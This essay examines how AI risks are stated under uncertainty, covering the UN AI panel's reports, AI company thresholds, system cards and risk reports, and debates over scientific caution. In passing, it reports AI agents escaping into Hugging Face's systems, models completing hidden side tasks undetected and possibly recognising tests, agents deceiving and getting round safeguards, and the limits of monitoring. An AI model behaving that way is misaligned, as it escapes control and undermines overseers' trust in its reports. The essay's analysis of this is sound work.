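The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also has no defined scale for likelihood or confidence, and gives no probability of catastrophe. The panel's 40 members wrote it in about a month and a half, one of them said at the UN launch. The panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as they get more freedom to act. Readers can't tell whether that risk is growing from one in a million or from 5%, which would call for very different responses.

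The panel does better on economics. It cites a survey with a median forecast of about 1.2% a year for US productivity growth by 2030, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI progress is rapid. It adds that experts disagree mostly about what happens within each scenario, and much less about the difference between scenarios. This gives an outcome, a date, a number and the source of the disagreement. The panel describes the 1.2% inconsistently, as AI's contribution to productivity in the main text and as total growth in the footnote. Still, the example shows that the panel could use this format, and LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe take much the same form.

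It also helps to say whether a figure is probably too high or too low. The panel quotes older tests of how well AI does AI research and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because models have improved since. Readers learn more from that than they would from "results may be out of date".

The panel's statement about its own agreement is less helpful. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). So a reader can't tell whether all 40 members stand behind the sentence about catastrophic outcomes or only a bare majority does. The panel also lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs and biological misuse. The list omits loss of control, although the panel elsewhere calls keeping AI agents controllable an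 unsolved problem. The list gives only examples, but a reader could easily mistake the omission for confidence.

Publicity for the UN panel's report dropped some of its caution. In a United Nations press release, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the realities it describes "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was more careful. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. One newspaper then ran the story under the headline *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*.

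The garbled headline was the newspaper's mistake, but Bengio's double negative made that mistake easier. "Cannot guarantee that it will not" is also a very weak claim, since science can't guarantee that a new bridge is safe either. AI companies use similar wording when they say they cannot rule out a danger. In Kent's terms, such wording means "possible" and gives no odds. It is legitimate to say this about an important risk that nobody can measure, but "We think this is possible, and we cannot say how likely it is" would have been harder to misread.

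The panel's second publication, a September 2026 brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems, is more careful in some respects. The accompanying release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains that the brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen later. The brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable, and few documents on AI state so clearly that uncertainty supports neither conclusion.

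The brief also defines loss of control, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control. An escape that engineers end after a few days could arguably meet the brief's definition but not the narrower one. If both groups later publish a probability of "loss of control", the two figures will not be comparable.

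In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the brief for a different reason. They argue that it treats the breach mainly as a failure to align the model, when it was also a failure of corporate oversight for which companies could be held liable. In its release, the panel calls neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation" and misaligned goals the graver concern, but doesn't say how much each contributed. A confidence scale could have made the panel rate each explanation separately, which would have shown critics exactly what they were disagreeing with, though it would not settle the dispute.

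The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to have its next annual report ready for a UN meeting in May 2027, so it could adopt a scale for expressing uncertainty before then.

### One sentence, rewritten

The panel's warning that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" contains no date, no definition of "catastrophic" and no indication of how likely "may" is. A fuller version, using LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026, could read:

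> By the end of 2050, AI could cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert on one forecasting panel put the chance at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. We have low confidence in these figures because no such event has ever happened, the main arguments are untested, and well-informed people's estimates differ by more than a factor of a hundred. We would raise our estimate if AI agents outside a test resisted repeated attempts to shut them down, and lower it if independent testers could reliably catch deliberately hidden misbehaviour in each new generation of models.

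The likelihood and the confidence are in separate sentences, as the American standards require. The percentages appear without a phrase such as "very unlikely", which some readers would take as reassurance and others as close to 20%. In the last sentence the writers commit to something others can check, so if AI agents do resist being shut down and the estimate stays the same, anyone can ask why.

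The statement is much longer than the original, and a journalist may well cut everything after the 5%. Its numbers also come from forecasters whose calibration on such questions nobody can test. If the 40 members could not agree to cite any figure, they could drop the second sentence, say in the third that they cannot estimate the odds, and keep the rest. The word "could" would then signal a possibility whose odds cannot be estimated, which is how Kent wanted "possible" to be used.

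## What does an AI company mean when it cannot rule out a danger?

AI companies use "cannot rule out" more narrowly than most people do. The phrase describes a new model's test results, and the company's own safety policy determines what happens next. The phrase is therefore more informative than an admission that nothing is certain, but much less informative than a probability.

### Thresholds, tests and the burden of proof

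Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels all rely on internal triggers for stronger safety measures (Mengesha, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2026). The usual trigger is a *capability threshold*, a description of an ability that would make ordinary safeguards inadequate. In 2025, for example, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using weapons of mass destruction. The company tests each new model against the threshold and adds safeguards if the model isn't below it.

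Suppose a company counts a model as dangerous if at least 20% of untrained people can complete a laboratory exercise with its help. The exercise is a harmless stand-in for one step of making a weapon.

| People who succeed | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% | Shown to be dangerous |
| 5 of 100 | 5% | 2% to 11% | Shown to be safe |
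| 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% | Not shown to be safe |

The last two trials measured the same success rate. The only reason the company can't rule out the danger in the last one is that it tested fewer people. "We cannot rule it out" can therefore mean that a model is close to the threshold, that the company knows little about it, or both.

Real thresholds are harder to test than this one. A word like "significantly" doesn't specify an amount, so a company could run a perfect trial and still have to decide how much help is significant. It also has to judge whether the harmless exercise is easier or harder than the dangerous task it stands in for.

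When a company cannot establish whether a model has reached a danger threshold, the model's safeguards depend on the burden of proof. The model gets stronger safeguards if the company has to show that it is below the threshold, but is released with the ordinary ones if someone has to show that it is above. In 2025, Anthropic's policy put the burden on showing safety by requiring the stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it.

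This rule also gives a company a reason to test properly, because an inconclusive trial leaves it with safeguards that it might not need. Under the opposite rule, a company could avoid safeguards by running small trials that never prove anything. But the stricter rule has drawbacks. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate researchers, and Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it.

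### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic first applied its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether the model needed them but "could not rule out the need". Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the weapons threshold not to need them. Opus 4 did clearly better on stand-in tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. The paper adds that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell which side it is on.

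The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who reported ways past the classifiers, and used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of Opus 4. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests put the model below the threshold. Anthropic did conclude that Opus 4 didn't need the next level of protections, ASL-4. It therefore found that the model had been shown to be safe for the higher level but not for the lower one.

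Anthropic called the decision precautionary, saying it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need time to improve them. But its own rule already required the higher protections for a model in this position, so the decision was probably less voluntary than "precautionary" suggests.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI defined a model's capability in biology as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) stated that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this but would treat the launch as High anyway. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, this was the first time OpenAI had treated a launch as High.

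The test results were mixed:

- On ten very hard biology questions from the testing group SecureBio, the agent got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. If every question had a 15% chance of a correct answer, luck alone would produce a score of four or more about one time in 20. SecureBio had also picked questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent.
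- On 350 virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score.
- Seven biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could help people with laboratory experience a great deal, but it also made mistakes that could set such people back by months.
- During some of SecureBio's other tests the product's behaviour changed, and it began answering after only a few seconds' thought. Its scores fell below o3's, which says little about what the model could do at its best.

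OpenAI mainly argued that each recent improvement looked minor, but several together could take a model across the threshold. This is a good argument, because a company that only compares each model with the one before may never see a large step. OpenAI also described its test results as lower bounds, since better prompts or tools might bring out more ability. A lower bound can never show that a model is below a threshold, so a company has to leave a safety margin and judge how large it should be. This is presumably why Anthropic wrote "sufficiently far below" in its rule and not just "below".

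In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI's decision as a precaution that other developers should copy. Fortune's headline for Nolan (2025), *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, wrongly presented help with biological weapons as an established ability, when the agent had simply not been shown to be safe.

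Companies can also overstate their certainty when they summarize their own findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with two sets of safeguards. Its summary states that the model can help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Later, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that the test results suggest this one "may" do so. A minister who read only the summary would think the evidence was stronger than it is.

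### What "low" means

Companies usually describe in words the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. In the September card, Anthropic calls the remaining risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". The summary of findings does not give a probability for this risk.

*Alignment risk* is the danger that a model will itself act against its developers' intentions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called it "very low, but not fully negligible". When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, it called the risk "low" in the system card's summary but "very low" in a later section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. In August it deliberately raised the rating to "low", but a reader who had seen only the uncorrected summary would not have noticed the change.

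In the September card, Anthropic attributes the August change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity tests. More uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a probability, for example when a very low estimate rests on an argument that could be mistaken. But readers can't tell how much of the change comes from new signs of danger and how much from Anthropic being less sure of its own assessment. Separate ratings for likelihood and confidence, like those the IPCC uses, would show this.

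The same vagueness affects the reasoning behind the ratings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case from claims that express likelihood in words. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and direct tests of their alignment. The rating is "unlikely" in two of the four and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

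Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, that each claim starts from even odds, and that the four lines of evidence are independent. Multiplying the odds gives

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{36}$$

or a probability of about 3%. If all four really rest on the same evidence, they add nothing to one another and the answer stays near 20%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that would weaken several of the four at once.

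Companies can also avoid giving a number by comparing a new model with an old one. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "significantly safer" in higher-risk scenarios than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That helps someone choose between the two, but it doesn't show how safe either model is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, also relies partly on a comparison. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated "very low", and it showed no new worrying tendencies. About three weeks later, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, so the earlier rating could no longer support the comparison.

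Ziosi and colleagues call this measure *marginal risk*, the difference between a new system's risk and some baseline. They found that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own last model and competitors' models. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the last, every release can look like a small change, yet the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the model before the first. OpenAI's reasoning about ChatGPT agent is a good defence against this gradual increase, but only if a company keeps applying it.

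### When nothing can be ruled out

A test *saturates* when models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one. Many of the tests in these frameworks are reaching that point. On a virology test with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. It also passed the level that Anthropic considers notable on each of two longer virology tasks. Such tests can no longer show that a new model is below the lower weapons threshold.

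Critics conclude that the frameworks are running out of ways to show that models are safe. One reply is that if companies bear the burden of proving safety, saturated tests push them towards caution, and for biological weapons this has largely worked. Anthropic treats its newest models as though they had crossed the lower threshold and applies the safeguards without trying to settle whether they have.

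That reply is weaker where no ready-made safeguard exists. In a test of whether AI agents could run campaigns to manipulate people, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. Both are fair criticisms of the test, but the model has still not been shown to be safe, so what happens next still depends on who bears the burden of proof.

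The risk that AI will speed up AI research is even harder to rule out, since companies want the ability that the threshold describes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a cybersecurity blog, Anthropic kept this risk at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, partly because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. METR's outside tests were consistent with this. Under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the next system card's treatment of this threshold.

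Companies increasingly fall back on human judgement, which doesn't saturate but is slow and noisy. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 from 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0.

Another exercise concerned the higher weapons threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Some knew plant diseases well and others were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. It still determined, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas,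 poor judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The exercise doesn't refute that finding, because it produced only five plans and the plant disease experts were not world leaders. But it makes the finding look more like "not shown to be dangerous" than "shown to be safe". Anthropic seems to have allowed for this, since it restricted access to the model's more advanced biological abilities anyway.

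Evidence that nothing went wrong has a similar weakness. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but it also found that the model was unusually good at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Suppose a company checks a million answers and finds no case of some bad behaviour. If its monitoring is perfect, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. If the monitoring catches only one case in ten, that limit rises to about 30 in a million, and if the model hides the behaviour completely, the check sets no upper limit on the rate. On 9 September, OpenAI added a statement to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

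### Who checks the company

The company that writes the threshold also runs most of the tests, interprets the results and earns money from the release. A rating of "low" is also correct only if the safeguards work. According to the cybersecurity blog's review, Anthropic disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. Readers of a company's reports have little chance of spotting such a gap if the company itself can miss it.

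Outside review can help. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, whose reviewers had seen some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. METR had also reviewed the 2025 pilot report. A company that shares confidential material with critics and lets them publish an unfavourable verdict gives readers more than its own assessment of the risk.

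Anthropic mostly decides when its risk reports get outside review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary. Since April 2026, the policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in Anthropic's corporate structure, to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and thinks it should request one next time. The August report contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which may catch errors but is not independent. Mengesha writes that Anthropic also allows itself to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them.

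Ordinary readers cannot check some of the claims AI companies make. A critique of OpenAI's 2025 decision, *ChatGPT Agent*, argues that OpenAI's security standard is so vague that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the details of a safeguard can help people defeat it. But that is a reason to give reviewers confidential access rather than to go without review.

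### Words in place of numbers

Regulation has not forced companies to be more exact. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for estimates of both the probability and the severity of each large-scale risk, but lets companies choose the format. They may give a probability distribution or pair a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. They may also pair "unlikely" with "high impact" or give only a score such as "moderate", so "low, but still not negligible" would probably be acceptable.

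Other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American rule that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. When an AI company calls a risk "low", readers can't tell where it would fall on that scale.

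AI companies can fairly reply that aviation and nuclear engineers have decades of data on failures, and that a made-up number would be worse than an honest judgment in words. A capability threshold is also practical, because a company can act on it without first agreeing on a probability. But Ziosi and colleagues argue that such a threshold mainly shows whether harm is possible. It often leaves out what determines how likely the harm is, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how well defended their targets are. Two models with identical test scores can therefore pose very different risks, which makes it hard to tell whether a given safeguard is excessive or far too weak.

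Ziosi and colleagues describe three problems as unsolved: how to tie the acceptable level of risk to actual harms, how to measure risk in a way that detects a gradual increase across the whole industry, and how to weigh harms against benefits when many of them are hard to quantify. Some researchers propose working through specific scenarios and setting numerical risk levels, as Murray and colleagues began to do for cyberattacks. Companies can define their own terms before that work is finished. If Anthropic wrote that "low" means a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 100 per year, for a harm of a stated size, the range would be very wide, but outsiders could at least argue about whether it was acceptable.

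## By what standard of evidence should scientists speak to the public?

A company can write rules for when its testers must say they cannot rule out a danger, but a scientist speaking to a journalist has no such rules. Suppose she has read the arguments about AI, finds them mostly sound, and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10%. No journal would publish that figure as a finding, because she can't demonstrate it to a colleague who starts from different assumptions. If she gives it to the journalist anyway, readers may mistake it for a scientific result, but if she says only what a journal would accept, they never hear what she considers the most important part of her view.

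### Slow on purpose

Cotra compares science to the courts, which throw out rumours about where a defendant was even though rumours are sometimes true. Scientists likewise refuse to count many arguments that should move a perfectly rational observer, so they reach the truth later than some individuals do. In return they get facts that people can agree on whatever they believed beforehand. Rules such as publishing a study's design in advance also guard against bias better than trusting each scientist to be fair.

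Cotra is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, but she has some sympathy for their objection to basing policy on extinction probabilities. If governments required less scientific support for their policies, she would expect vaccine bans sooner than careful AI regulation. Opponents of vaccines also have a theory, a strong conviction and an explanation of why the experts are too slow to see that they are right.

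But Cotra also thinks these norms "have a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than scientists can reach agreement about it. She would speed up the science rather than abandon the norms. Ten or fifteen years ago, people argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised. Those questions now have answers, and researchers can study thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting round safeguards. Cotra thinks scientists might reach a consensus strong enough to support technical standards in time, though she doesn't say in her essay how likely this is.

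That hope seems more realistic for some claims than for others. Scientists could soon agree on how often agents deceive people in tests, and still disagree about whether such behaviour leads to catastrophe. The comparison with courts suggests a way to act despite that disagreement. A judge can authorise a search on evidence much too weak for a conviction, because a mistaken search does less harm than a mistaken conviction.

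### The cost of being wrong

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this reasoning the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

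A little algebra makes the point exact. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true, $a$ the loss from accepting it if it is false, and $b$ the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has the lower expected loss when

$$(1-p)\,a < p\,b, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If wrongly passing the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the scientist needs to be 99.9% sure that it is safe. If wrongly passing the buckles is only four times as bad, 80% is enough. By the same formula, someone who won't warn of a danger until they are 95% sure of it is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That may be sensible for a minor side effect, but hardly anyone would defend it for a threat to millions of lives.

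Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they considered that sure enough. He also wondered whether they had ever framed the question this way.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the batch is 99% likely to be safe, and the doctor needs 99.9% while the vet needs only 90%. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe, the doctor will use it when she shouldn't, and if he declares it unsafe, the vet will throw away a vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. If he reports the 99% probability instead, both can decide correctly.

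This division of labour is attractive for AI because it lets elected governments weigh the harms and benefits. But Jeffrey himself saw great difficulties with it. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and it doesn't look much like real science, where textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching probabilities. Rudner had also anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view.

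### Borderline tumours

Douglas (2000) raises a more practical problem in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Scientists make choices with public consequences long before anyone calculates a probability. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, and counted the tumours. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency re-examined the female rats' liver slides in 1980, and seven pathologists examined them again in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three examinations produced different tumour counts from the same slides. When the seven pathologists disagreed about a slide, they voted, and the published account called four votes out of seven a "consensus". Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

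Classing every doubtful growth as harmless will make dioxins look safer than they are, and classing every one as cancer will make them look more dangerous. Hiding which rats received which dose usually helps, but here the higher doses had left visible liver damage that could reveal them. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse. In her account, they can use values to decide how to handle doubt, but never as evidence.

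AI researchers face similar choices. Suppose they read 1,000 records of an agent's work and find two clear cases of deception and 18 doubtful ones. The rate is 0.2% or 2%, depending on how they classify the doubtful cases. An expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe may rest on dozens of such decisions by other people. Researchers can preserve much of Jeffrey's proposal by publishing both rates, but they can't do this for every small choice, so some of their values will remain in the result.

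Another danger is that people add caution at several stages. The researchers might class all the doubtful cases as deception to be safe. An expert who then privately estimates a 2% risk might say 5% for the same reason, and a minister might double that. Each step is understandable, but the minister ends up acting on 10%, which nobody believes. It's better to keep the estimate as honest as possible and add caution once, when someone makes the decision.

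Jeffrey's proposal works less well when experts disagree about the probabilities. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic ended at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. If a safeguard is worthwhile only above 1%, a minister who hears both figures gets opposite advice. To choose between them, she has to settle a scientific dispute that the scientists couldn't settle. Individual experts can still follow Jeffrey, since they can report their own credences without anyone else accepting them. A panel that has to agree on one sentence has a harder task, because its members must decide together which claims have enough support to include.

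### Reporting a belief or an argument

Numbers can also start the wrong argument. Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, describes two customs for talking about unprecedented events. Under *inside view norms*, people report what their own model of the world implies. Under *Knightian norms*, they first allow for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still put the chance at 20%, because the future often turns out to be something nobody had a concept for. Two hundred years ago, nobody asked to name the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have said computer science. (Ngo uses Knight's name loosely, since he is willing to put a rough number on the unknown part. One commenter preferred the term "model error".)

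Speakers and listeners can misunderstand each other when they disagree about whether a stated probability includes an allowance for the unknown. Suppose a speaker who hasn't included one says that AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The listener assumes the allowance is included and finds such confidence absurd, so they argue about whether anyone can predict the future and never discuss AI. Ngo says that this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky. He recommends describing the model instead of giving a probability, for example by saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive". The listener can then ask about those paths, regardless of whether they would translate the statement into 10% or 90%. Experts who do give a number should explain how much allowance for the unknown it includes.

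Several commenters objected that doubting a model needn't make anyone less worried. This is easy to check. Take an expert whose model gives 90%, but who sees a 40% chance that the model is badly wrong:

| Risk if the model is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56% |
| 50% | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% |
| 90% | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 90% = 90% |

The size of the correction depends on what the expert would believe without the model. One commenter became more pessimistic because AI is so unpredictable, reasoning that a system must be hard to control if you can't foresee its abilities.

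Another commenter thought the two sides disagree about how to reason, and that better wording wouldn't bring them together. Ngo replied that this may matter little once people discuss the details, and that the first step is to show that the worry isn't crazy. A third suggestion was that people who appeal to the unknown should explain why this subject is unpredictable, as one can for a pinball's path beyond a certain number of bounces.

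Ngo's advice works well between people who have time to examine each other's reasons, but less well for a minister, because "vanishingly few paths" may only reflect what one expert could imagine. The minister also needs the number and, as another commenter recommended, the conditions under which the expert would consider the model broken.

### Do experts understate or exaggerate?

Climate science has a longer record of public warnings than AI, and some of them can now be compared with what happened. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In 2001 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, had overestimated the rise in both sea level and temperature, but Brysse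 and colleagues found that its next three reports were mostly either about right or too low.

They think the main cause is the culture of science, in which researchers value restraint and distrust anything that stirs emotion. Outside pressure also encourages restraint. In February 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman promised no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011. The 1992 warning was reasonable because it described something that could happen, but NASA was criticized as though it had made a failed prediction.

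Committees may understate risks more than individuals do. For its 2007 report, the IPCC had to project how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would raise sea level. Observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice moving much faster than the models allowed. The report's writers couldn't agree on how to estimate any further speed-up, so they left it out and said so. Their range for 2100 was 0.18 to 0.59 metres. Michael Oppenheimer and others criticised the omission that same year, and some individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. Anyone who remembered the IPCC's range but not the caveat would have thought 0.59 metres was close to the worst case. A consensus report on AI could mislead in the same way if it left out whatever its writers couldn't agree to quantify.

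The evidence suggests a general bias toward understatement but does not prove it. Brysse and colleagues relied on a handful of reviews that partly used the same data, and they acknowledge that each mistaken projection may have its own cause. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg says that climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Scientists have also faced pressure to overstate. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* argues that people began to treat talk of uncertainty as climate denial, although uncertainty had once been a reason to act.

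The climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists owe the public every caveat, but that they also want to prevent harm, and the media reward simple, frightening statements. He said each scientist has to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and he hoped that meant being both. His critics usually quote only the part about frightening statements.

It isn't clear which way AI experts lean, because their record of predicting the speed of progress is a poor guide to how well they judge its harm. A reasonable guess is that official panels lean towards restraint, as the IPCC does, while the individuals who get the most attention lean towards dramatic claims in one direction or the other.

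### Who gains from a warning?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI. They asked for more government investment in defence. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, the consumer group Public Citizen accused the companies of fighting safeguards that would help. A company can benefit from warning the public, by making its products sound powerful and bringing in public money, and also from reassuring the public, by keeping regulators away.

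Campaigners also have incentives, because alarm brings them donations and attention. Sceptics can build an audience by criticising hype, and a professor who has called the danger science fiction for ten years would find it embarrassing to change position. These incentives don't show who is right. Someone with a motive to say something might say it whether or not it is true, so their word is weaker evidence, but the motive doesn't weaken their arguments.

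How strongly a statement shows that experts believe what they say depends on what they stand to lose by making it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an executive would warn of disaster if he believed in it, and a 60% chance if he didn't. If you started out 50% sure that he believed in it, his warning should make you only 57% sure. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a researcher would resign in protest if she believed in the danger, and a 1% chance if she didn't. From the same starting point, her resignation should make you 95% sure that she believes in it. These figures are invented, and they concern only sincerity, so the researcher may still be mistaken about the danger.

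Warning the public became riskier for AI executives on 12 November 2026, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They claim the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. Their evidence includes cyberattacks by AI systems and company leaders' statements about the danger.

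Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes two of the quotations in the complaint. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. His remark sounds more like a quip than a forecast. In 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and the chance of it going well at 75%. That is a real estimate, but of an undefined outcome. The quotations are evidence that company leaders have thought about disaster, but they don't show that a particular model is dangerous. The record of actual cyberattacks is much better evidence of that.

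The campaigners' wording sometimes goes beyond the public evidence. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) refers to AI systems "that Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks". The cyberattacks have happened, but on biological weapons, companies have said only that their models may be able to help, or that they can't rule it out. That possibility is alarming, but the headline presents it as something the models already do.

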